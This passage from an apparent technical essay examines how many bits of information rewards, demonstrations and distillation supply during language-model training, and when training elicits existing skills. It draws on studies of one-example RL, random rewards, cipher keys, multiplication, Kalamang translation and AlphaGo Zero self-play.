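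In the main comparison, Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Training the copy took 50 to 100 times less computing power, partly because it could learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches.

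Lu contrasts reinforcement learning, which supplies a fixed number of bits per episode, with distillation, which supplies a number that grows with the length of the attempt. But in this experiment the teacher began as the same base model as the student and had learned only from its own rewards. By the data-processing inequality, it could not pass on more new information about the reward rule than those rewards had supplied. The student received many more numbers per attempt, but the teacher had needed thousands of graded attempts to learn what they conveyed. An evaluator who can trace a teacher's training this way can apply the teacher's limit to the student as well.

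That limit does not apply with an independently trained teacher, which can supply methods that the student would not have found from rewards. Lu cites results from the Qwen3 team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800.

Lu also repeated the distillation experiment with only one mathematics prompt. The student made 5,120 attempts at the problem, with the teacher grading every token, and roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. The training set had one example, but the teacher's scores could carry far more information than the answer to that problem.

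*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that dense feedback from a teacher helps only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has capabilities that the student's training did not already cover. A teacher from the same model family without such capabilities was not useful, even if it had a higher test score.

A weaker teacher can bring out knowledge that the student already has. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but made it worse at following instructions. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B, which had never seen the documents, as the teacher on unrelated chat prompts. Instruction following recovered almost completely, and the score on the document questions rose to 41%. The teacher could not have supplied facts from the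 documents, so if the extra five points are not noise, the student must already have had the knowledge behind them.

### One problem and nearly two million attempts

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on a problem about wind pressure on a sail. It had to work out a constant from one set of measurements, use it in a second case and take the cube root of 2,048. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems brought the score to 75.2%, and training on 7,500 brought it to 75.4%.

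"One example" refers only to the size of the training set. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts. The best MATH500 score came at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied about 1.9 million bits.

The answer key gives a far lower limit, because someone who had it could have computed all 1.9 million rewards. The key was a single number, 12.8, and the base model already gave that answer in 6.3% of its attempts, so the key's surprisal was about 4 bits. Choosing this problem from the pool of 1,209 adds at most 10.2 bits. If the team picked the best of 100 saved versions of the model, that adds at most 6.6 more. The total is at most about 21 bits, plus whatever the model could learn from the wording of an ordinary algebra problem.

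Twenty-one bits cannot contain the algebra, geometry and number theory in MATH500, so the result is very strong evidence of elicitation. But it doesn't show that the elicited skill was mathematical reasoning, because part of the improvement came from presenting answers properly. The base model sometimes failed to give a final answer, and in one case just repeated the word "Highlight". Wang and colleagues say better presentation may explain most of the gain for some training problems, although the sail problem seems to have added something more.

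Their other runs with the sail problem show how little depended on the reward:

| Training signal | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% |
| Entropy term alone, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for 929725, a wrong answer the model never gave | 64.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to give | 57.0% |
| Reward for 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, the answer in the data set | 74.8% |

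The entropy term, a standard part of many training recipes, encourages the model to vary its outputs. It contains no information about the right answer, yet it alone produced about 70% of the gain from the full method. Rewarding the answer 929725 gave almost the same result as the entropy term alone, because the model never earned the reward. When the rewarded answer was 4, the model learned to give that wrong answer to the training problem and still did much better on the test than before training.

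The test scores also kept rising after the rewards had almost stopped supplying new information about the answer. The model was solving the sail problem nearly every time before step 100, so further successes were expected and added little information. Its average score on six benchmarks still rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after step 150, so the later progress seems to have come from continued variation in its attempts.

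The effect was much smaller in a Llama model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 after training on the sail problem, and only to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. The 4-bit figure for the key also applies only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Another base model might assign 12.8 a higher or lower probability, so the evaluator would have to measure its surprisal again.

### Rewards from a coin toss

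Even rewards that supply zero bits may be enough to raise a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each answer a 50% chance of a pass regardless of its content. The model's score on MATH-500, initially 49.4%, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding certain wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested box by 13.8.

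Like the coin-toss label described earlier, each random reward has a full bit of entropy but no mutual information with the right answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, extend this to a whole training run. If the rewards are random and no training decision depends on correctness, swapping the answer key for any other leaves the distribution of possible runs unchanged, so the model cannot have learned anything from the key.

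Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo2 models usually improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, the alternatives to correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

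#### A habit that training strengthened

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code while solving problems, though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* likewise concludes that much of the training simply made the model use this strategy more often.

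The shift toward code cannot explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, using code 90% of the time would give a score of 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Using it every time would add 11.5 points, about half of the observed 21.4. At least one kind of answer must also have become more accurate.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its training signal disappears, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards can therefore raise the probability of likely tokens more freely than that of unlikely ones, and over many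 updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the 2025 paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It proposes instead that random rewards harm stronger models less, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers to be rewarded by mistake.

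#### Remembered answers and poor prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

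The team then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable. This is good evidence that memory contributed to the MATH-500 results. Remembered answers and a latent ability to reason are both information already in the base model, so an evaluator needs new problems to tell them apart and cannot do it by counting reward bits.

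Part of the gain may come only from correcting a poor starting prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning disappeared when they measured it against the base model's score without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward experiment by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training, close to the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat a base model given a standard prompt and a few worked examples, a comparison that is easy to try.

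#### The same rewards for two base models

Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of training. Near the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

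Because the problems were new, memorized answers cannot explain these gains. But the effect was erratic across twelve versions from mid-training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and only three gains above 10. These averages are easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' unstable runs than the best scores are. They are also safer to use, because choosing the best of eight runs by test score uses the answer key and can add as many as 3 bits.

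In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave two versions of the model the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Both versions received the same number of rewarded mistakes, so the theory about stronger models producing fewer mistakes cannot explain the difference. The two versions must have responded differently to the same updates.

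The prompt also mattered. The team replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% on real problems to 68.5% in its best run. When the entire prompt was random tokens, its scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no problem or answer, but it determined which existing abilities the model practiced.

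An evaluator can use random rewards as a control, much like the shuffled labels described earlier. If the model improves as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the correct rewards were not needed to supply the skill. The result is harder to interpret when only correct rewards help. For example, the OLMo-2 model at the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and almost nothing from random ones. The correct rewards may have taught it arithmetic, or supplied the few bits it needed to pick out a method it already knew.

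## Estimating how many bits a skill takes and whether a few demonstrations can teach it

To tell whether correct rewards taught OLMo-2 arithmetic, an evaluator has to compare the number of bits the rewards supplied with the number needed to specify what the model lacked. For example, the 13-number TinyLoRA update holds 208 bits, enough to store two cipher keys but to spell only about ten words of an unfamiliar language.

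### The size of the missing part

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task complexity measures the information a base model lacks for a skill. For a skill S and a base model M₀, it is K(S | M₀), the length of the shortest program that performs S at the required score, where the program can use M₀ without counting it toward that length. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on K. Finding the exact value would require ruling out every shorter program, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

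An upper limit on K can show that the data had room for the skill, but showing that they were too small requires a lower limit. Suppose a chemistry course fills 5 million bits and the fine-tuning data only 1 million. The data could still contain everything the course teaches, because a much shorter description of the same material may exist.

Counting gives a lower bound on the number of bits when the skill contains something arbitrary. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that at most 2ᵐ strings can have descriptions of m bits or fewer, so there are too few short descriptions to cover every possibility. If someone picks one of N equally likely passwords after the base model's training has ended, describing the choice takes at least log₂ N bits on average, whatever program is used. Much the same is true of the vocabulary of a language the model has never seen.

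The length of a program also depends on the programming language. According to the same work, switching languages changes the shortest length by at most a constant, because one can add a translator from one language to the other. For a small skill, that translator can be longer than the program for the skill itself. Multiplying two numbers in Python takes only three characters, `a*b`, because multiplication is built into the language. Similarly, a skill takes fewer bits to specify when the base model already has the abilities it relies on.

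A successful fine-tuning run gives an upper limit on the missing part too. Anyone with the base model can rebuild the skill from the training data and the training code, so

K(S | M₀) ≤ B + length of the training code,

where B includes the prompts if they were informative. The same code works for chemistry and for chess, so it contains neither. If ten yes-or-no labels are enough to produce a skill, the model lacked at most ten bits of it, apart from this fixed cost. Those ten bits could still include an essential fact, such as the catalyst in the earlier example.

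### A cipher key

The key to a letter-substitution cipher pairs each letter of the alphabet with its replacement. There are 26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so a random key takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits to specify.

A single demonstration can supply all the bits in a substitution cipher's key. Suppose Alice sends Bob the encrypted version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains every letter. Bob has the original sentence and knows it was encrypted with a substitution cipher. The replacement for T could be any of 26 letters, so it takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. The replacement for H could be any of the remaining 25, so it takes 4.6 bits, and so on. Repeated letters take no bits because Bob already knows their replacements. The total is 88.4 bits, the size of the key. A model that didn't use the rules of a substitution cipher, and gave all 26 letters equal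 probability each time, would need 35 × 4.7 = 165 bits for the sentence's 35 letters. The extra 76 bits come from the model's poor predictions and add nothing to the key.

How many bits the skill takes depends on the score the evaluator requires. A sentence that lacks only J, Q, X and Z leaves log₂ 4! = 4.6 bits of the key unknown. Those four letters make up about half a percent of English text, so a model that learned only the rest of the key would still decrypt more than 99% of letters correctly.

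Pass-or-fail rewards supply the key much more slowly, at no more than one bit per episode. 88 rewards have 2⁸⁸ (about 3.1 × 10²⁶) possible outcomes, fewer than the number of keys, so a training run that has to work for every key needs at least 89 episodes. To approach this minimum, the model's attempts would have to pass about half the time. If the model guesses the meaning of one encrypted letter per episode, it needs about 185 episodes on average, even if it remembers every result. If it has to guess the whole key at once, it will almost never pass.

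The minimum of 89 holds only if the prompts don't reveal the key, but encrypted English does reveal it in principle. English text carries roughly 1.5 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 for random letters, and the difference of 3.2 bits per letter is information about the key. A codebreaker who could check every possible key would therefore need only about 28 encrypted letters.

Language models may be unable to use that information. *Rashid* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to identify the language behind an encrypted text and undo the cipher. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, and it failed to decipher the text even with explicit instructions. This may be partly because such codebreaking needs a lot of text.

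The 88.4 bits are also useless to a learner that doesn't know how to apply a key. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a model that learned this from more than 250,000 prompts, each with a new random key. It could then work out an unfamiliar key from pairs of encrypted and plain letters in its prompt and apply it to further letters, with slightly higher accuracy than a standard attack based on letter frequencies. The keys in its training data contained up to 250,000 × 88.4, or about 22 million, bits, but those bits didn't help with the next key. The model kept the procedure, which a person could state in one sentence.

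An evaluator can test whether the base model already knows how to use a key by putting the key in its prompt. If the model then decrypts correctly, fine-tuning on the encrypted fox sentence would teach it this particular key and elicit the decryption skill it already has.

### Long multiplication

A key is arbitrary, so no rule can shorten it. Multiplication is very different. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and writing down an eight-digit answer for each takes 26.6 bits, or 2.2 billion bits for the whole table. The method taught in schools is tiny by comparison. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them and so on, each digit cₖ of the answer follows from

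sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k,

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋,

where rₖ is the carry and r₋₁ = 0. A Python version takes about 150 characters, or 1,200 bits, for a receiver who can add and knows the products of single digits. It also works for six-digit numbers, for which the table would have 10,000 times as many entries. Someone who knew only the table would overestimate the size of the skill almost two million times.

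An answer without any working can give a learner that knows nothing about multiplication up to 26.6 bits, so 46 answers can carry as many bits as the program. A learner that tried every program, starting with the shortest, might well find the right one from that many examples. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, instead adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error.

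In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems with answers but no working. The answers carried up to 2.1 million bits, nearly 1,800 times the length of the program. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of answers completely right, on both training and test problems. A larger model did no better.

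The team then trained a model of the same small size on the same problems with the working written out. For 12 × 34, the working lists 48, then 360, then the running sum of 408. After each pass through the data, the team removed eight more tokens of working from the start of each solution, until only the answer was left. The model solved 100% of test problems without writing any steps. In another experiment, a model trained without written steps reached 99% when it also had to predict the running value sₖ + rₖ₋₁ internally for each digit. Those values follow from the two numbers in the problem, so a learner with unlimited computing power could have worked them out from the bare answers. They helped because training on them taught the model which intermediate results to compute.

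Bai and colleagues trace the failure to the middle digits. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten products of single digits, and the model trained on answers alone never learned to combine them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from how the computation is laid out, and that multiplication itself doesn't require connections between distant digits, because each step of the school method uses only two digits and a carry. The result also depends on the model. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model reached 95%.

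Even when B is larger than K, the model may have been unable to extract the skill from the data. If so, any success must have come from something other than that data.

### One trace or a full explanation

Written steps can still leave the rule unclear. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 182 + 376. The working shows no carry from 2 + 6 and a carry from 8 + 7. A person would infer that sums above 9 carry, but the steps also fit the rule that the second column always carries, or that a column carries whenever exactly one of its digits is odd. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, so a learner with no idea of the rule would need 100 bits to learn which ones carry, even ignoring carries from the previous column. The three columns of this sum supply three of those bits, and the sentence "carry 1 if the total is above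 9" supplies the rest.

The team's solution was algorithmic prompting, which spells out every step and its reason in the prompt. They tested it on Codex without changing the model's weights. The addition prompt had three worked examples with answers of up to five digits. Codex solved 90.5% of problems with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% for the best other prompt. Given two worked examples of multiplication, Codex solved 79.7% of problems with seven-digit answers, compared with 5.5%. At least one factor in each multiplication problem was below 1,000. Addition accuracy fell when the team left out the equation showing how each carry arose.

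To check that Codex was following the prompt, the team put errors into the addition steps. Errors in a few steps did little harm, but the same kind of error in every step reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so the model was using the procedure in the prompt. It may already have known the correct procedure, since a person who can add may also follow wrong instructions. The multiplication prompt relied on Codex's existing ability to multiply a number of up to three digits by a single digit, and supplied a way to combine the results. So two or three examples can convey a procedure if they spell it out and the model can carry out each step.

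### How few examples are enough in theory

Learning theorists have studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a set of possible rules C as

TD(C) = max over rules c in C of the size of the smallest set of labeled examples that only c fits.

The learner knows the set C, but the teacher doesn't know how the learner works, so the examples have to work for any learner that picks a rule consistent with them. Goldman and Kearns chose this condition to exclude secret codes, in which the teacher's choice of examples encodes the name of the rule.

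Suppose a machine has 20 switches and raises an alarm only when certain ones are all on. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If three switches matter, four examples are enough to identify the rule. In one, only those three are on and the alarm sounds. In each of the others, one of the three is off and the alarm stays silent. The four labels carry at most 4 bits, so most of the information must be in the teacher's choice of switch settings. An evaluator who counted only the labels would wrongly conclude that four examples were too few to teach the rule.

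The number of examples needed can also be far larger than the number of bits. If at most one of 1,000 mushrooms is poisonous, there are 1,001 possibilities, and identifying the right one takes about 10 bits. If mushroom 417 is poisonous, that one example is enough, because the rest must be safe. If they are all safe, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any mushroom left out could be the poisonous one.

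*The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) measures examples by their total length in bits instead of their number. It proves that some programs need only one example, but that this example can be arbitrarily long. Its learner tries programs from the shortest upwards and returns the first that fits. In one experiment, the learner learned to move the first symbol of a string to the end from two examples, 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101. One example would not have been enough, because it would also have fitted a shorter program that drops the first symbol and always adds the same symbol to the end.

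Examples in these experiments usually took fewer bits than the program they taught. This is consistent with the argument that data cannot teach more than they contain, because the learner already prefers short programs and the examples only have to rule out those that come earlier in its list. Together, the examples and the learner's code describe the program. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, likewise note a limit on how much shorter than the program the examples can be. A language model's preferences also affect which rule it infers from a few examples, but nobody can list those preferences in order.

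### Examples made for a particular learner

A teacher who knows exactly how the learner works can do even more with a few examples. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) introduced a way to compress a training set of images into a few synthetic ones. The method repeatedly adjusts the synthetic images so that a network trained on them does well on the original task. In a later version, *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), five images were enough for a network to reach 90% of the accuracy it got from the full MNIST set. On CIFAR-10, training on 100 synthetic images raised the network's accuracy from 12.9% to 60.0%, three quarters of its accuracy with the full set.

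Although five images are few examples, they hold a lot of data. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so five images take about 125,000 bits at 32 bits per pixel. That is about 30 times the length of Blier and Ollivier's code for all the MNIST labels. The results above also depend on knowing the network's starting weights. When those weights are random, the images can't be tailored to one starting point and have to contain more generally useful information.

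*'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020) showed that soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of naming one, make it possible to learn more classes than there are examples. For instance, suppose three classes, A, B and C, lie along a line from 0 to 1. The example at 0 is labeled "60% A, 40% B", and the example at 1 is labeled "40% B, 60% C". A classifier weights each label by how close its example is, so at position x the scores are 0.6(1 − x) for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6x for C. A scores highest in the first third of the line, B in the middle third and C in the last. Two examples can separate any finite number of classes this way, but *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021) points out that the classes have to lie roughly along a line.

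With many classes, a soft label is a long list of precise numbers, and an evaluator should count the bits in all of them, not just the bits needed to name one class. The same applies when a developer trains a language model on another model's probabilities instead of its text. Odd-looking text optimized for a particular model is easier to detect, because its total surprisal under the base model would be high. Ordinary demonstrations, written for human readers, are unlikely to exploit a model's weights this way.

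### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, which makes it a good language for testing whether a model can learn from one source. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book tests how well a model translates between Kalamang and English when given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Its creators suggested that models could learn to translate from the grammar book in their prompt.

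Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated sentences and word pairs. The table shows how well Gemini 1.5 Flash translated with different material in its prompt. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
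|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The translated material makes up less than a fifth of the book but accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The whole book did somewhat better for translation into Kalamang, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to its covering more of the words in the test. A 9,000-token list beat the 81,300 tokens of explanations in both translation directions. However, adding a separate 68,400-token description of the language's grammatical features to the translated material helped Gemini recognize sentences with scrambled word order.

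Vocabulary is as arbitrary as a cipher key, so no explanation of Kalamang grammar could replace the word list. The list has 3,813 entries. If someone who knows a word's English meaning needs about 20 bits to spell it in Kalamang, the whole list takes about 76,000 bits. A few ordinary sentences can't contain that much vocabulary, and learning it from pass-or-fail rewards would take at least 76,000 episodes, since each reward gives at most one bit.

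How much a model learns from a set of sentences depends on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's translated sentences. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. Gemini did better translating into English, with 33.1 against 28.6. Fine-tuning Gemini on the sentences gave scores 6 to 12 points lower than either of these setups. An evaluator who had tried only that last run would have greatly underestimated how informative the sentences were.

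A model may fail at a skill even when the prompt describes it completely. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports tests in which models translated invented languages using prompts that contained every rule and word they needed. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences grew longer. Most of the errors were wrong word choices, invented words or words left untranslated.

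### Three examples and a rule book

A recent fine-tuning method shows how misleading a count of examples can be. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, set out to train a model on written instructions with as few as three example questions. In one test, the model had to calculate the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, which it couldn't see during the test. The method works as follows:

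1. A model splits the instructions into separate rules and writes thousands of new questions about them, using the three examples as a guide to the format.
2. It picks out the rules that apply to each question and answers with those rules in its prompt.
3. The model being trained learns to give the same answers without seeing the rules.

Qwen3-8B got 36% of prices exactly right after training on answers to 8,000 generated questions. It got 3% when it trained only on answers to the three original questions, even though all 30 rules had been in the prompt when those answers were produced. The shopping carts in those three questions involve only a few of the rules, so training on the answers couldn't teach the others.

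The right basis for counting bits is the store's set of discount rules, not the three examples or the 8,000 questions. A rule that combines one of six customer types, one of eight product categories and one of ten discounts takes log₂ 480, or about 9 bits, to specify. Thirty such rules take about 270 bits, and somewhat more with spending limits and promotional codes. The models that wrote the questions had access to the discounts only through the instructions and the three examples, so by the data-processing inequality the generated data can't contain more information about the discounts than those sources do. The generated questions gave the model many chances to learn the same few hundred bits.

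For Kalamang, the three examples came with about 50,000 tokens of reference material. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark's extract of that length contains a grammar overview, a table of word parts and the complete word list. Asawa and colleagues' trained model scored 24.5 on a similar measure of overlap, against 15.9 for a model without the material. This is good evidence that the model learned part of the language in training, since the base model had hardly any chance to learn it before.

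In the shopping test, Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% of prices right with all 30 rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training on 8,000 generated questions. As with the cipher, the model couldn't apply the rules, and more data about their content didn't help.

Rewards can improve a model's ability to use reference material without supplying the content. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good translations while reference material about the language was in the prompt. The trained models translated languages absent from their training better than models that had only the prompt or had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The rewards couldn't have contained the vocabulary of those languages, so the models must have become better at finding it in the reference material.

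## When computation supplies the skill and the data do not

A learner can work out a skill through computation, even when the training data are too small to hold it. This is an exception to the argument so far, which was that the base model must already have had such a skill. Someone who has just read the rules of Go knows enough, in principle, to find the best move in any position, but still plays badly. Years of games against equally inexperienced friends would improve that person's play, although the friends know nothing that doesn't follow from the rules.

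### Twenty-nine million games from one set of rules

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe an extreme case of this, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. It started with random weights and no human games, and learned by playing against itself:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. A neural network guides this search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning.
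2. The program plays one of the moves that the search explored most.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. The improved network then guides the next games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, whose training had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that were previously unknown.

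At one bit per game, the results of 29 million games could carry at most 29 million bits. But anyone with the rules, the training code and the random seed could replay every game, so the results add no information to those three. (The real run used many machines in parallel, so an exact replay would also need a record of their timing, which contains no information about Go.) *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes, and the rules of Go should be no longer. At 300 bytes, they would take 2,400 bits.

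Suppose an evaluator guesses that superhuman Go takes 10 million bits, a modest figure for a network with tens of millions of weights. Subtracting 2,400 bits leaves almost all of those bits attributed to the base model, which had random weights and played random moves.

### Why unlimited computation makes almost everything latent

The mistake is in the 10 million figure. A skill's size, as defined earlier, is the length of the shortest program that performs it, however long that program takes to run. For Go, that program can be very short. It uses minimax, which follows every possible game to its end and picks the move with the best result, assuming the opponent does the same. Minimax takes only a few lines of code beyond the rules, so the skill is about as small as the rules, and the subtraction no longer assigns millions of bits to random weights.

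The corrected calculation is consistent but not very useful, because it implies that a beginner who knows the rules lacks no information about how to play. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements, far too many for any computer to search. Shannon's measures have the same limitation. The rules determine the best moves, so someone who knows the rules and can compute without limit has no uncertainty left for training to reduce.

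Many other skills would count as already learned for the same reason. A model that had learned the axioms of arithmetic would count as having learned every theorem that follows from them. A model that had been given a public encryption key would count as having learned the private key, because the public key usually determines it. A model that had learned the laws of quantum mechanics would count as having learned, in principle, how any two chemicals react.

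Training that gives a model a skill it lacked is teaching, whether the skill comes from the data or from the computation done in training, so AlphaGo Zero's training was teaching. A small number of bits in the data is therefore weaker evidence of elicitation when the skill follows from things the model already knows. The objection does not apply to arbitrary information, such as a randomly chosen password or the Kalamang word for "river", because no amount of self-play would reveal it.

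Prequential coding would have given a better answer for Go than the length of the rules does. An untrained network that assigns equal probability to all 361 points and a pass needs log₂ 362, or 8.5 bits, to encode each move, and fewer as it learns. Over millions of games the excess description length would be very large, a result that Donoway and colleagues associate with teaching. The method gives this answer because its learner is a real network with limited computing power. The rules correctly give a far smaller limit on the information in the games, but relying on that limit would hide that the network had to learn to play.

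### Description length with a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds the limit on computation into the definition. For data X and a time limit T, the time-bounded description length is

MDL_T(X) = min { |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)] },

where the minimum is over programs P that finish within T steps, and |P| is the program's length in bits. Each program must be able to generate data and to compute the probability of any data it is given. If P* is the program that gives the minimum, its length |P*| is the epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this much computing power can use. The remaining term, E[−log₂ P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which looks like chance to that learner.

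Suppose a secure random-number generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output contains about 128 bits of information for a learner with unlimited computation, but for any learner that can't break the generator, it has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure.

The same idea gives Go three very different sizes:

| Computation allowed | A program that plays superhuman Go | Approximate length |
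|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The rules and a search through every possible game | A few thousand bits |
| 40 days of self-play before the first move | The rules, the training code and a seed | 100,000 bits |
| 5 seconds per move | The trained network and its search | Up to 640 million bits |

The last two lengths assume 12 kilobytes of compressed code, not counting standard libraries, and 40 million weights at 16 bits each. A better method might shorten either program. But nobody can run the minimax search or repeat the training within five seconds per move, so the program has to contain the results of earlier computation, which AlphaGo Zero's training produced.

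The paper estimates epiplexity by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and encoding afterwards takes another 2N operations per token. For each compute budget, the estimate uses the combination that gives the shortest total description. The length of the network's description comes from either prequential or requential coding. Prequential coding usually gives a figure several times larger, but requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method provides a low-compute signal for each batch of training data.

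One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The experimenters trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned a simple pattern, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation and learned a lot of structure, although that rule also takes only 8 bits to specify.

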